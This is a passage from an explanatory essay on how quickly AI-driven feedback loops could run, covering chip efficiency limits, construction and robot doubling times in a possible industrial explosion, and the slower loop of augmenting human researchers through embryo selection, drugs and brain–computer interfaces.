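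Physical experiments are a more serious problem. Multiplying *r* by labour's 60% share assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, meaning that extra labour can partly make up for a lack of laboratories and test wafers. Under that assumption, a hundred times as much labour with the same equipment raises research effort about 16-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could raise it only 2.5-fold. Historical data offer little evidence about which elasticity is more accurate, because chip companies added researchers and equipment together. According to Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, how much AI can accelerate a field depends on the strength of such bottlenecks, the share of research tasks that AI performs, and its productivity at them.

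Experiments probably limit chip design much less than they limit research on new processes, since designers can test most of their ideas in simulation. Forethought's single value of *r* covers both. That value also applies only after AI has taken over all the thinking in hardware research, which Forethought expects to happen later than in software because the tasks are more varied and much of the knowledge passes between specialists without reaching the AI laboratories. Huxiu similarly says that most real examples of chip design remain inside chip companies.

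### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could become about six orders of magnitude more efficient, measured in arithmetic operations per joule. The calculation uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. One joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If an operation erases about ten bits, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, so they could improve about three-million-fold, or by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

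Only about two of those orders of magnitude are available to CMOS, the transistor technology in today's processors. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to send signals along the wires between them. They estimated a 50% chance that improvement would stop before chips became 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times. Newer chips have already achieved some of that improvement. Making transistors smaller will also stop helping, probably by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, according to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*.

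The other four orders of magnitude would require a different kind of device. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit. But in *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, splittinginfinity expects it to be useful mainly in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove. A new kind of device would need new manufacturing processes and perhaps new machines, so most of the possible improvement would have to come through the slow routes.

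Suppose every round made chips four times as efficient. A 200-fold improvement would take four rounds, or about 12 years at 37 months per round and just over four years at 13 months. A millionfold improvement would take ten rounds, or about 31 years at the slower pace and 11 years at the faster one. Thirteen months per round is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that designers could move to entirely new devices as quickly as they now send a new layout to an existing factory.

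## How long it takes to build chip factories, power plants and robots

One round of the chip production loop, from new chip factories to more chips to more AI, currently takes several years, and people do nearly all the physical work. Published estimates suggest that if machines did all of that work, output could double about once a year at first, and perhaps much faster later.

Besides getting better chips out of existing factories, the machines in this loop would have to mine and transport raw materials, put up buildings, make equipment, supply power and run everything. They would also have to build more robots, because a fixed number of robots could build only a fixed number of factories a year.

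### Construction times today

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts the usual construction time for a factory at one to two years in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The fastest large ones take about six months, but chip factories and power plants can take much longer:

| Project | Time from start of construction to first use |
|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis | 122 days |
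| Tesla's car factory in Shanghai | 168 days |
| TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona | about 3.5 years |
| Two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia | just over 10 years each |

xAI built its Colossus 1 data center quickly, partly by using an empty factory and bringing in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a larger grid connection. Epoch AI estimates that the data center had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips by September 2024 and twice that by February 2025.

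Some of the construction time goes to labour, such as pouring concrete, laying cables and installing machines. TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled installers for delays in Arizona. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months.

Waiting for equipment can take longer than construction. Standard machinery arrives within weeks, but specialised items can take over a year. Part 3 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* separates the time it takes to make a machine from the time the order spends in a queue. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years for one because manufacturers have so many orders. More transformer factories would shorten the queue, so Binder leaves queueing time out of the calculation of how fast an automated economy could grow.

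Permits and grid connections can delay a project that is otherwise ready. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Binder's fastest scenario assumes no regulatory delay, which depends more on politics than on engineering.

Even with unlimited labour and no need for permits, some steps take a minimum time. Concrete and furnace linings have to cure. A new chip factory has to make wafers, test them and adjust its machines until enough of the chips work, and each batch takes months.

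### How fast computing capacity is growing

People are already adding computing capacity very quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the amount added each quarter had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months in the later period. The record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Most of this growth comes from higher spending. At Forethought's rate of one doubling every two years, the computing power per dollar of AI chips rises only 1.4-fold a year, so buyers have to spend about 1.8 times as much each year to reach 2.5-fold growth. By this rough count, extra spending accounts for about three fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and more computing power per dollar accounts for the rest. AI has helped with some chip designs, but its labour has probably contributed very little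 to either part so far.

Buyers can't keep increasing their spending at this rate from their present income. The New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If spending levelled off and chips kept improving at the same rate, the capacity added each quarter would double every two years instead of every nine months.

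AI can also pay for its own expansion. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that leading AI companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run might earn $20 or more if it did the work of an office employee, and the company could spend the profit on more chips. This is a feedback loop even if AI does none of the construction, but its generation time includes the years people take to build a chip factory.

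### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes what would happen if machines also took over construction and manufacturing. An *industrial explosion* is a period of rapid growth in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. No single robot would have to copy itself, as long as the factories together could make every machine they contain.

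Forethought divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phone cameras and advising them in real time. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run companies and two from office workers who move to manual jobs. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the number of workers can grow without limit. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures.

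Forethought expects this loop to be slower than the software loop for two reasons. First, robot technology improves more slowly, with efficiency doubling perhaps every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. Second, each round takes longer. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, whereas manufacturers would need years to make millions of copies of a perfect robot. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years.

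### From a factory's output to a doubling time

The speed of this loop depends on how much equipment a factory makes in a year relative to how much it contains. If a robot factory contains $1 billion of buildings and machines and makes $1 billion of the same things each year, it produces a copy of itself in a year. If it makes only $0.5 billion a year, the copy takes two years.

Forethought applies this to American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital. At that rate, the capital would take about two years to reproduce itself. The calculation leaves out the cost of labour, which is roughly half of the total, but factories that never close would probably make up for that. Better management by AI might make the process two to four times faster, so Forethought estimates a year or less.

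Growth is faster than this if each new machine goes to work at once, and slower if it has to wait for a building. Binder's simplest model includes both effects. If a factory's yearly output is *a* times its capital and new capital takes *T* years to come into use, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* × *e*^(−*gT*)

The doubling time is then 0.69/*g*. The table gives it in months:

| Yearly output relative to capital | No delay | 6-month delay | 1-year delay | 2-year delay |
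|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.6 |

Factories that are 16 times as productive double 16 times as fast if there is no construction delay, but only about three times as fast if construction takes two years. The more productive the factories become, the more their doubling time depends on construction time.

The delay in the formula is shorter than the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, builders use the first steel six months before the factory is finished and install the last machine just before the end, so the average delay is about three months.

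Another way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. Forethought supposes that a $100,000 robot does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, since it works day and night and matches the best workers. It would earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the owner now recovers over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factory would have to pay for itself in about one year, and that part of the price would rise tenfold. Forethought therefore gives this method less weight, although the method also gives a doubling time of about a year. Current wages are also a poor guide because they would fall if robots became plentiful.

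Binder avoids the problem by using the government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. He combines these with data on equipment to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow if machines did all the work with today's production methods. The table adds one obstacle at a time and gives the resulting doubling time in months.

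| Obstacles included | Wartime shifts | Every machine runs all week |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Robots and chips cost money | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| Construction delays | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| People consume part of the output | 26.0 | 14.6 |

The last row makes the largest difference and depends on how much people choose to consume. It is close to the result of an Epoch AI growth model that 80,000 Hours cites, in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 raise growth to 30% a year, a doubling time of about 2.6 years.

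An economy would not reach these speeds at once, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools and would have to build up the right industries first. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and two more to double again.

After that, growth could be faster than the table suggests, because today's production methods suit expensive human workers. Robots don't need offices or driver's cabs. Building machines to last 30 years also makes little sense when the economy doubles every year, so manufacturers could use cheaper ones that wear out sooner. Some older methods that used more workers and less machinery would become attractive again. Binder's central estimate of the doubling time with such changes, but no new technology, is four to eight months,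 before allowing for consumption.

### Acceleration

If the technology stayed the same, the doubling time would too. Forethought expects it to fall, because products usually get cheaper as an industry makes more of them. It estimates from the record of other industries that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before robots became half as expensive and growth became twice as fast.

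Forethought also estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude, or about 17 doublings, with the energy available on Earth. At a constant one doubling a year, this would take 17 years. If growth started at that rate but became twice as fast with every three doublings, it would take a little under five years, and the next doubling would take about a week. Forethought's range for how many doublings it takes for growth to become twice as fast is one to five, which gives a total of two to seven years. These totals all assume that construction delays shrink as fast as costs do. If a delay of several months remained, the late doublings would take months too.

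Forethought gives this loop about an 80% chance of accelerating on its own, higher than for software or chip technology. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in the technology makes growth accelerate, as long as resources don't become much harder to extract.

### How fast could it become?

Forethought uses biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are probably too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains and can act on what they sense. An egg becomes an adult in seven days and a female lays up to 100 eggs a day, so one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Rats, a more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

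The fruit fly shows that physics allows a small machine with a brain to copy itself in about a week, but not that a machine could copy a chip factory that fast. A fly grows by eating food that other organisms have made, and it only has to produce another fly. A chip factory needs extremely pure silicon and hundreds of kinds of machines, none of which it makes itself. Forethought also points out that flies can't follow arbitrary instructions, because there is no code for programming a fly's brain.

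As a way around this, a reader of Forethought's essay proposed biological robots that could multiply as fast as flies, merge into larger bodies and then build ordinary mines and factories. The robots would solve a labour shortage, but the factories would still take as long to build and start up as any others.

Smaller machines might be quicker to build. An engineer who commented on Binder's series estimated that a machine shop at a fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster when the equipment is smaller. Ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The small shops could multiply first, but they would eventually have to build larger ones.

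Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out an energy limit that doesn't rely on biology. A power system can't double faster than it produces the energy needed to build another one. Today's solar farms take about 1.6 years to produce that much, counting the whole supply chain. Binder then designs a system for speed, using thin plastic solar panels that roll out across the ground and last only a year. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, it would produce the energy used to make it in about ten days. After adding the factories that make the parts and the time they take to build, Binder gets a doubling time of about 16 days.

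If energy were the only limit, doublings could therefore happen within weeks. Binder warns that robots and chips might be a tighter limit, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and that their limits are harder to calculate.

### Shulman's case and the objections

The researcher Carl Shulman made an influential case for rapid industrial growth in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that once AI can do any mental work, it can guide human workers and help convert existing industry, above all car factories, to making robots. The robots then build more factories. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots instead.

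The usual precedent for converting industry quickly is the Second World War, when American car companies switched to making aircraft. The switch was fast, but it still took years. Ford broke ground on its bomber plant at Willow Run in 1941 and didn't reach its target of one aircraft an hour until 1944.

Several objections concern physical resources. Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer ores, but mining is only about 1% of economic output. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment to produce the same amount of metal, which would barely slow the economy. Gold and silver might be harder to replace. A commenter on the series calculated that extracting as much of both as we do today from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, though manufacturers would use less as prices rose.

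A stronger objection is that fossil fuels would run short. Building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. In Binder's model, switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage lengthens the doubling time from about 10.5 months to 18.5, not counting construction delays and consumption. Switching to nuclear power lengthens it to about 17 months. A commenter objected that four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Even so, the shortage of fossil fuels slows growth by a factor of about two without stopping it, and better solar technology would recover some of the lost speed.

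Regulation could have a larger effect. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, include it among nine arguments against very fast growth, and conclude that such growth is plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Binder replies that a ban in one place would move the factories elsewhere, and that any country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This is a good argument that someone would eventually build an automated economy, but a weaker argument that this would happen quickly, because ordinary permits can slow growth without any ban. In the simple model with *a* = 1, adding a year for permits to a six-month delay raises the doubling time from about 12 months to 17.

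Sceptics object that robots have improved much more slowly than language models. Forethought agrees, and says one reason is that data about physical tasks are expensive to collect. Binder replies that robots are held back by control rather than hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery, so machines can do skilled work when something competent directs them. An AI that could do every remote job could also operate such machines. This reply is convincing for tasks that people already do by remote control, but it assumes the capability that the sceptics doubt.

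Robots might also fail at a few tasks for a long time. Binder argues that if people still had to do one in 20 tasks, they could all move to those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. But workers would run short much earlier if those tasks took years to learn, as installing chipmaking machines does.

A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, made the broader criticism that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, since the calculations begin by assuming that machines can do all the work. They are more useful as an answer to people who accept that assumption but still expect ordinary growth.

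An intelligence explosion depends most on how fast chip production can grow, and chip production could grow more slowly than the rest of the economy. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips could well become the main bottleneck, because more spending may not speed up such a complex industry. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long construction times by building more chip factories at once. If a country started ten factories together, it would have all ten after three and a half years. But it could equip them only if the makers of lithography machines had also expanded, and those companies depend on specialised suppliers. Another reader suggested that manufacturers could expand production of older kinds of chips much faster, since these don't need the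 most advanced lithography machines. Older chips use more energy for the same computation, so relying on them would require more power plants.

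## How long it takes to augment human researchers

In the human-augmentation loop, people made more capable by technology do the research. One round takes 25 to 30 years when it starts with an embryo, because the child has to grow up and train before doing research. Adults can start using a new tool, drug or implant much sooner, but so far only AI tools seem to have made researchers much more productive.

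### Engelbart and Vinge

Douglas Engelbart planned a loop of this kind in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He argued that what people can achieve depends on their innate ability and on their tools, language, working methods and training, and that engineers could redesign the last four together. He recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because his laboratory would employ programmers itself, so better programming tools would speed up its work on the next tools. He called this the "regenerative feature".

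Each round of Engelbart's loop takes only as long as writing a tool and learning to use it, perhaps weeks or months, but the gain per round turned out to be small.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called this approach "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so engineers could add to the brain without first working out what intelligence is. This argument looks weaker now, because developers have built very capable AI by training it on data, without fully understanding intelligence either.

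Good's argument for an explosion works much the same with people in place of machines. A participant in *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, rewrote it that way: an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, who would leave ordinary human intelligence far behind. Another participant objected that no such person could be an expert in every field, since each one takes time to learn. The larger difference from Good's machines is the length of a round, which varies a great deal between methods:

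| Method | Time until the augmented person does research | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | days to months | value of work up 1.4 to 2 times, by users' own estimates |
| Drugs | hours, after about ten years of development | a few IQ points at most, while the drug lasts |
| Brain–computer interfaces | weeks to months, after years of trials | none shown for healthy people |
| Choosing among ten embryos | 25 to 30 years | about 6 IQ points, before losses in treatment |
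| Editing embryos | 25 to 30 years | unknown |
| Repeated selection on laboratory cells | 26 to 35 years, once the technology exists | 60 to 115 IQ points in theory |

### Choosing embryos

In fertility treatment, doctors fertilise several eggs in the laboratory and implant one of the resulting embryos. They can first take a few cells from each, read the DNA and use a genetic score to predict a trait such as height or intelligence. Parents who chose the embryo with the highest score would gain, on average,

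gain in IQ points = *E* × 15 × √(*v*/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and *v* is the share of that variation that the genetic score can predict. The formula halves *v* because siblings differ genetically only about half as much as unrelated people do. *E* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group exceeds the group's average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

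Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, made the best-known estimate. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples, assuming that the predictable differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points. In the formula, a standard deviation of 7.5 points corresponds to a *v* of 0.5, so they were assuming a genetic score that could predict half of the variation in IQ. No such score existed, and the 2016 article forecast that researchers would find the relevant genes within five to ten years.

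Later estimates have been lower. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which uses data from 2016 and 2017, calculates that common genetic variants could predict about a third of the variation in intelligence, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 9 points. Using the best genetic score of the time would have gained about 3. Patients often have only about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing, implantation or pregnancy. After allowing for these losses in two groups of real patients, Branwen got gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points.

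By 2025, companies were selling predictions of intelligence to fertility patients. *How to Make Superbabies*, which is enthusiastic about genetic enhancement, estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos adds about 6 IQ points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis that uses a *v* of 0.14, also gives a figure of about 6. One family could never tell whether selection had worked, because siblings often differ by more than that anyway, but the gain would be clear in the average of a large group.

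More embryos help less and less:

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if *v* is 0.5 | Gain if *v* is 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 |

A small rise in the average can still produce many more exceptional people. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. In a group whose average is 6 points higher, with the same spread, about one in 215 would. But few people would be in that group, because fertility treatment is expensive and unpleasant. Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use it for this purpose. If 10% of a generation gained 6 points, the whole generation would have about a quarter more people above 145.

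If those people did all the research, having 25% more of them would speed it up by about 14% in the Jones-type model with a λ of 0.6. A generation takes about 27 years from conception to the end of a doctorate, so at 14% per generation, the pace of research would double in about 140 years. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

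### Editing embryos and repeated selection

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so the gain doesn't depend on having many embryos to choose from. But each edit to a gene related to intelligence would add very little, and every additional edit risks damaging the cell. Researchers also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence. A genetic score can predict well using variants that tend to occur alongside the causes, but copying such a variant into an embryo would achieve nothing.

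The first children from edited embryos were born in China in 2018, after a scientist tried to make them resistant to HIV. They are still in primary school. Even if he had been able to make them brilliant, they would not start doing research until about 2045.

Shulman and Bostrom thought a different technology, *iterated embryo selection*, could produce much larger gains. Laboratory staff would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. No embryo would have to become a child before the next round, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the new sperm and eggs could mature in six months or less.

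Ten rounds that each added 6 points would raise IQ by 60 points, and ten rounds at Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 would raise it by 115. These totals are optimistic, because selection gradually uses up the genetic variation among the original donors. A gain of 115 points from an average of 100 would give an IQ of 215, which is far beyond any score that psychologists can measure, so nobody knows what such a person could do. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which advocates pursuing several of these technologies, labels its comparison a "table of made-up numbers".

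Ten generations of ordinary embryo selection would take about 250 years if people had children at 25. Ten six-month rounds in the laboratory would take five years, and Branwen suggests that the whole process might take only a year. But the embryos do no research, so these rounds aren't cycles of the feedback loop. They raise the gain per cycle, but the generation time is still the laboratory work plus the 25 to 30 years that the final embryo needs to become a researcher.

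Nobody can yet do iterated embryo selection with human cells. The main technical obstacle is making sperm and eggs from stem cells, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Iterated embryo selection*. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University made eggs from human skin cells by a different method, but only about 9% of the fertilised eggs grew for six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The wiki entry cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from sperm or eggs made from stem cells. Even if laboratories began iterated selection in 2033 and finished it within a year, the first people born from it would start doing research around 2061.

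Public opposition could add to the delay. Surveys cited in the same entry found that 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom replied that in vitro fertilisation had similarly low support until the first healthy baby was born in 1978. Opinion can change quickly, as it did then, but people who accept a treatment for infertility may still object to one that gives some children an advantage over others.

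### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a machine. Some devices also send signals into the brain. Adults can use one, so there is no wait for a child to grow up, but surgeons have to implant the best devices, and developers have to test each new design in animals and then in people. Neuralink, a company founded in 2016, first implanted a device in a person in January 2024.

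Once a device works, learning to use it is quick. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who had almost lost the ability to speak. He first used his implant 25 days after surgery. After half an hour of training, the system could recognise words from a 50-word vocabulary as he tried to say them. On the second day, it recognised about 90% of his words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and its accuracy later rose to 97.5%.

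Vinge guessed in 1993 that even 100 bits a second would greatly help people who had had a stroke, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. Measured rates for producing language are much lower:

| Way of communicating | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, Stanford (2021) | about 18 |
| Attempted speech, Stanford (2023) | 62, with about a quarter of the words wrong |
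| Attempted speech, Davis (2024) | about 32 |
| Fast typing | 120 |
| Ordinary speech | about 150 |

At about one bit per letter, 62 words a minute is roughly 5 bits a second, a twentieth of Vinge's lower figure. In 2025, the Davis group turned brain signals into a synthetic voice with almost no delay, but listeners could identify only about 60% of the words. Such devices can transform a paralysed person's life, but a healthy researcher would communicate faster with a keyboard.

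Faster devices might not help much either. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's reasons for doubting that interfaces would lead to superintelligence. Surgery is risky, our eyes and hands are already good at getting information in and out, and the brain is probably limited in other ways. One person also couldn't simply download another's knowledge, because each brain represents ideas in its own way. Zheng and Meister's estimate that people think at only about 10 bits a second supports Bostrom's view. If it is right, the brain would use almost none of the capacity of a connection that could carry a million bits a second.

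This is a strong argument against expecting faster communication to make people think faster. It applies less to devices that would do some of the thinking, such as an artificial memory. No one has shown that such a device would make a healthy person better at research, so there is no basis yet for estimating the gain.

### Drugs and AI tools

Developing a new drug usually takes a decade or more. Once available, a stimulant can work within an hour, but its effect ends when the person stops taking it. *Biointelligence explosion*, by the philosopher David Pearce, argues that the benefits of drugs, if any, don't accumulate, whereas changes to the genome could. A drug would give researchers a single boost unless they used it to find a better drug.

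The boosts are small. Branwen told the reading group's organisers that it would not be surprising if creatine, a common food supplement, gave ordinary people 3 extra IQ points, which was the result that surprised them most. According to a LessWrong *FAQ* on amplifying human intelligence, combining many weak methods probably wouldn't produce a strong one. It describes embryo selection as the first weak method with good evidence.

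AI tools are the fastest way to augment a researcher, because people can start using a new model the day they get access. In METR's survey, users estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. These gains come from the software loop, so they have the same generation time.

It is uncertain how long people remain useful in such a partnership. Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Kasparov played the first major match of this kind in 1998, and for some years afterward such teams could beat the best programs. Modern programs are so strong that a human partner adds little. In the *SRG 4* discussion, one participant argued that a team of people and ever better AI would have no upper limit. Another replied that in that case most of the superintelligence would come from the AI.

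### A human generation against a software cycle

To be generous to the human loop, suppose that each new generation of researchers is a thousand times as productive as the last. This is far more than anyone has shown to be possible. A software loop that takes three months completes 100 rounds in 25 years and 120 rounds in 30 years, which would multiply efficiency as follows:

| Gain per three-month software cycle | After 25 years | After 30 years |
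|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 132 | 349 |
| 10% | about 13,800 | about 92,700 |

The software loop needs a gain of about 7% per three-month cycle to match a thousandfold gain in 25 years, or about 6% to match one in 30. Software has recently improved by about 78% every three months. At that pace, it would reach Forethought's rough limit for software, a 10¹²-fold improvement, in twelve years, when the first augmented children would be finishing primary school.

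If each cycle raised efficiency by 10%, efficiency would have risen 21-fold by the time the children were eight, before the human loop had produced anything.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, software that is a thousand times as efficient lets us run a thousand times as many AI researchers, which helps less than making every researcher a thousand times as productive. Second, the software loop may not last 25 years. If it stopped early because AI could not learn some part of research, a generation of exceptional people might overcome the obstacle, as Good hoped in 1962.

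### Whether the gains would continue

Hanson doubted that the first gains would lead to ever faster ones. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), he argued that people make the easiest improvements first. Students become better at learning as they learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because design problems had become harder.

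The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *My Superintelligence Skepticism* that very intelligent adults don't usually get any more intelligent, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence.

The Flynn effect and Caplan's observation both come from cases without a working feedback loop. Researchers disagree about why scores rose, but the proposed causes include better nutrition, less exposure to lead and smaller families. Smarter people had not set out to make the next generation smarter still. Caplan's experts had no means of changing their own brains. Yudkowsky uses this limitation to argue for an explosion in AI. He argues that people gained enormously from farming, science and computers but could never use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

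Hanson's general point fits genetic enhancement better than his examples suggest. When *v* is 0.14, choosing from ten embryos instead of two adds about 4 points, while choosing from 1,000 instead of 100 adds only about 3. Repeated selection eventually runs out of genetic variation, and better genetic scores can't predict more than the genes determine. For the gains to continue, each generation would have to invent a new method, such as designing genes that no person has had.

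New methods would also be slow to test. According to the *FAQ*, the central difficulty is finding out what raises intelligence. Researchers could check an AI improvement within hours or weeks. To check whether a new gene made people better scientists, they would have to wait for children with the gene to grow up, so even the research step could take decades. Testing the children's intelligence at age ten would be faster but less reliable.

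### How much of the delay is biological

For methods that begin with an embryo, the delay is almost entirely biological. Very able children might start research at 18 instead of 27, which would shorten the round by about a third. Selection among human genes could not shorten it to hours or weeks, because that would require a brain that matured and learned much faster than any human brain. Since the generation time has a firm minimum, Ord's theorem also rules out singular growth in this loop, however capable each generation became.

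Augmenting adults with implants or drugs avoids the wait for a child to grow up. The slowest steps are development and safety trials, which better researchers or AI might shorten. A safer design might also need fewer trials. But the user would still think at the speed of neurons, so even a much more able researcher could not think a thousand times as fast as an unaugmented one.

People are also slow to multiply. Unlike a new copy of an AI model, every augmented child needs parents, teachers and years of training. An implant is easier to spread, but each one currently requires brain surgery. So even with an excellent method, augmented people could take years to become a large share of the world's researchers.

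The argument from biology is weakest where machines do most of the work. If researchers use AI to design experiments and write programs, they only have to choose the goals and check the results. The cycle is then nearly as fast as the software cycle, as long as they can keep up.

### Whether slowness is an advantage

A slow loop would give society more time to adapt. Even a child with the potential to be a much better scientist than anyone alive would take two decades to become one, and parents, schools and governments could watch it happen. They could study the first group of augmented children before deciding whether to create another. Yudkowsky describes a similar benefit in a scenario where AI speeds up economic growth only gradually, which gives people some chance to react to the unprecedented disruption.

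Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than AI, but concluded that it wasn't. A small group of enhanced people could become a sinister elite. Humans also evolved to compete, sometimes violently, whereas designers might be able to build a more benign mind from scratch.

More intelligent people might solve the problem of making AI safe, or they might build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) considered iterated embryo selection perhaps the only form of amplification, apart from whole brain emulation, strong enough to change the odds much, but could not tell whether it would improve or worsen them. One reason for concern was that AI development is easier to divide among researchers than safety work, so adding brilliant researchers might speed up development more than safety.

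The time to adapt also depends on the other feedback loops being slow. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety* thought genetic engineering could probably raise intelligence, but that altering embryos would take too long to help with safety before AI matched people. Governments would have to hold back AI for about 27 years for a generation of augmented researchers to solve the safety problem first. The longest wait in Amodei's proposal is 90 days per model, less than a hundredth of that.

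## What happens when several loops run at once

When several feedback loops run at once, the shortest one tends to produce most of the early progress, but a longer one can determine how far progress goes. Within a single loop, each step starts only after the previous one finishes, so the times add up. Separate loops can run in parallel, and their gains multiply because effective compute is computing power times software efficiency.

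### Why software would lead

Suppose AI took over all the work in software, chip technology and chip production on the same day. Software research would produce a new model in about three months. Even if designing a chip took only a week, a model trained on the new chips would take about 13 months, and building a new chip factory would take years. Software could therefore go through four generations on existing chips before the first model trained on new chips was ready. For this reason, Forethought thinks software could drive the vast majority of progress even if AI automated chip research at the same time. That conclusion would be wrong if software gains ran out within the first few generations.

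Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, and chip production last. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI laboratories can produce the necessary training data from their own work. Chip research involves physical experiments, which make it harder to check automatically whether an AI has done a task well. Chip production also requires capable robots, and robotics has improved slowly. Companies that want fast progress have a further incentive to start with software research, because automating the quickest feedback loop gains them the most.

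Companies would probably choose between improvements in the same way. They would start with prompts and fine-tuning. As these quick improvements ran out, they would turn to slower ones, such as new chip designs that existing factories can make. They would also look for ways to speed up the slow improvements.

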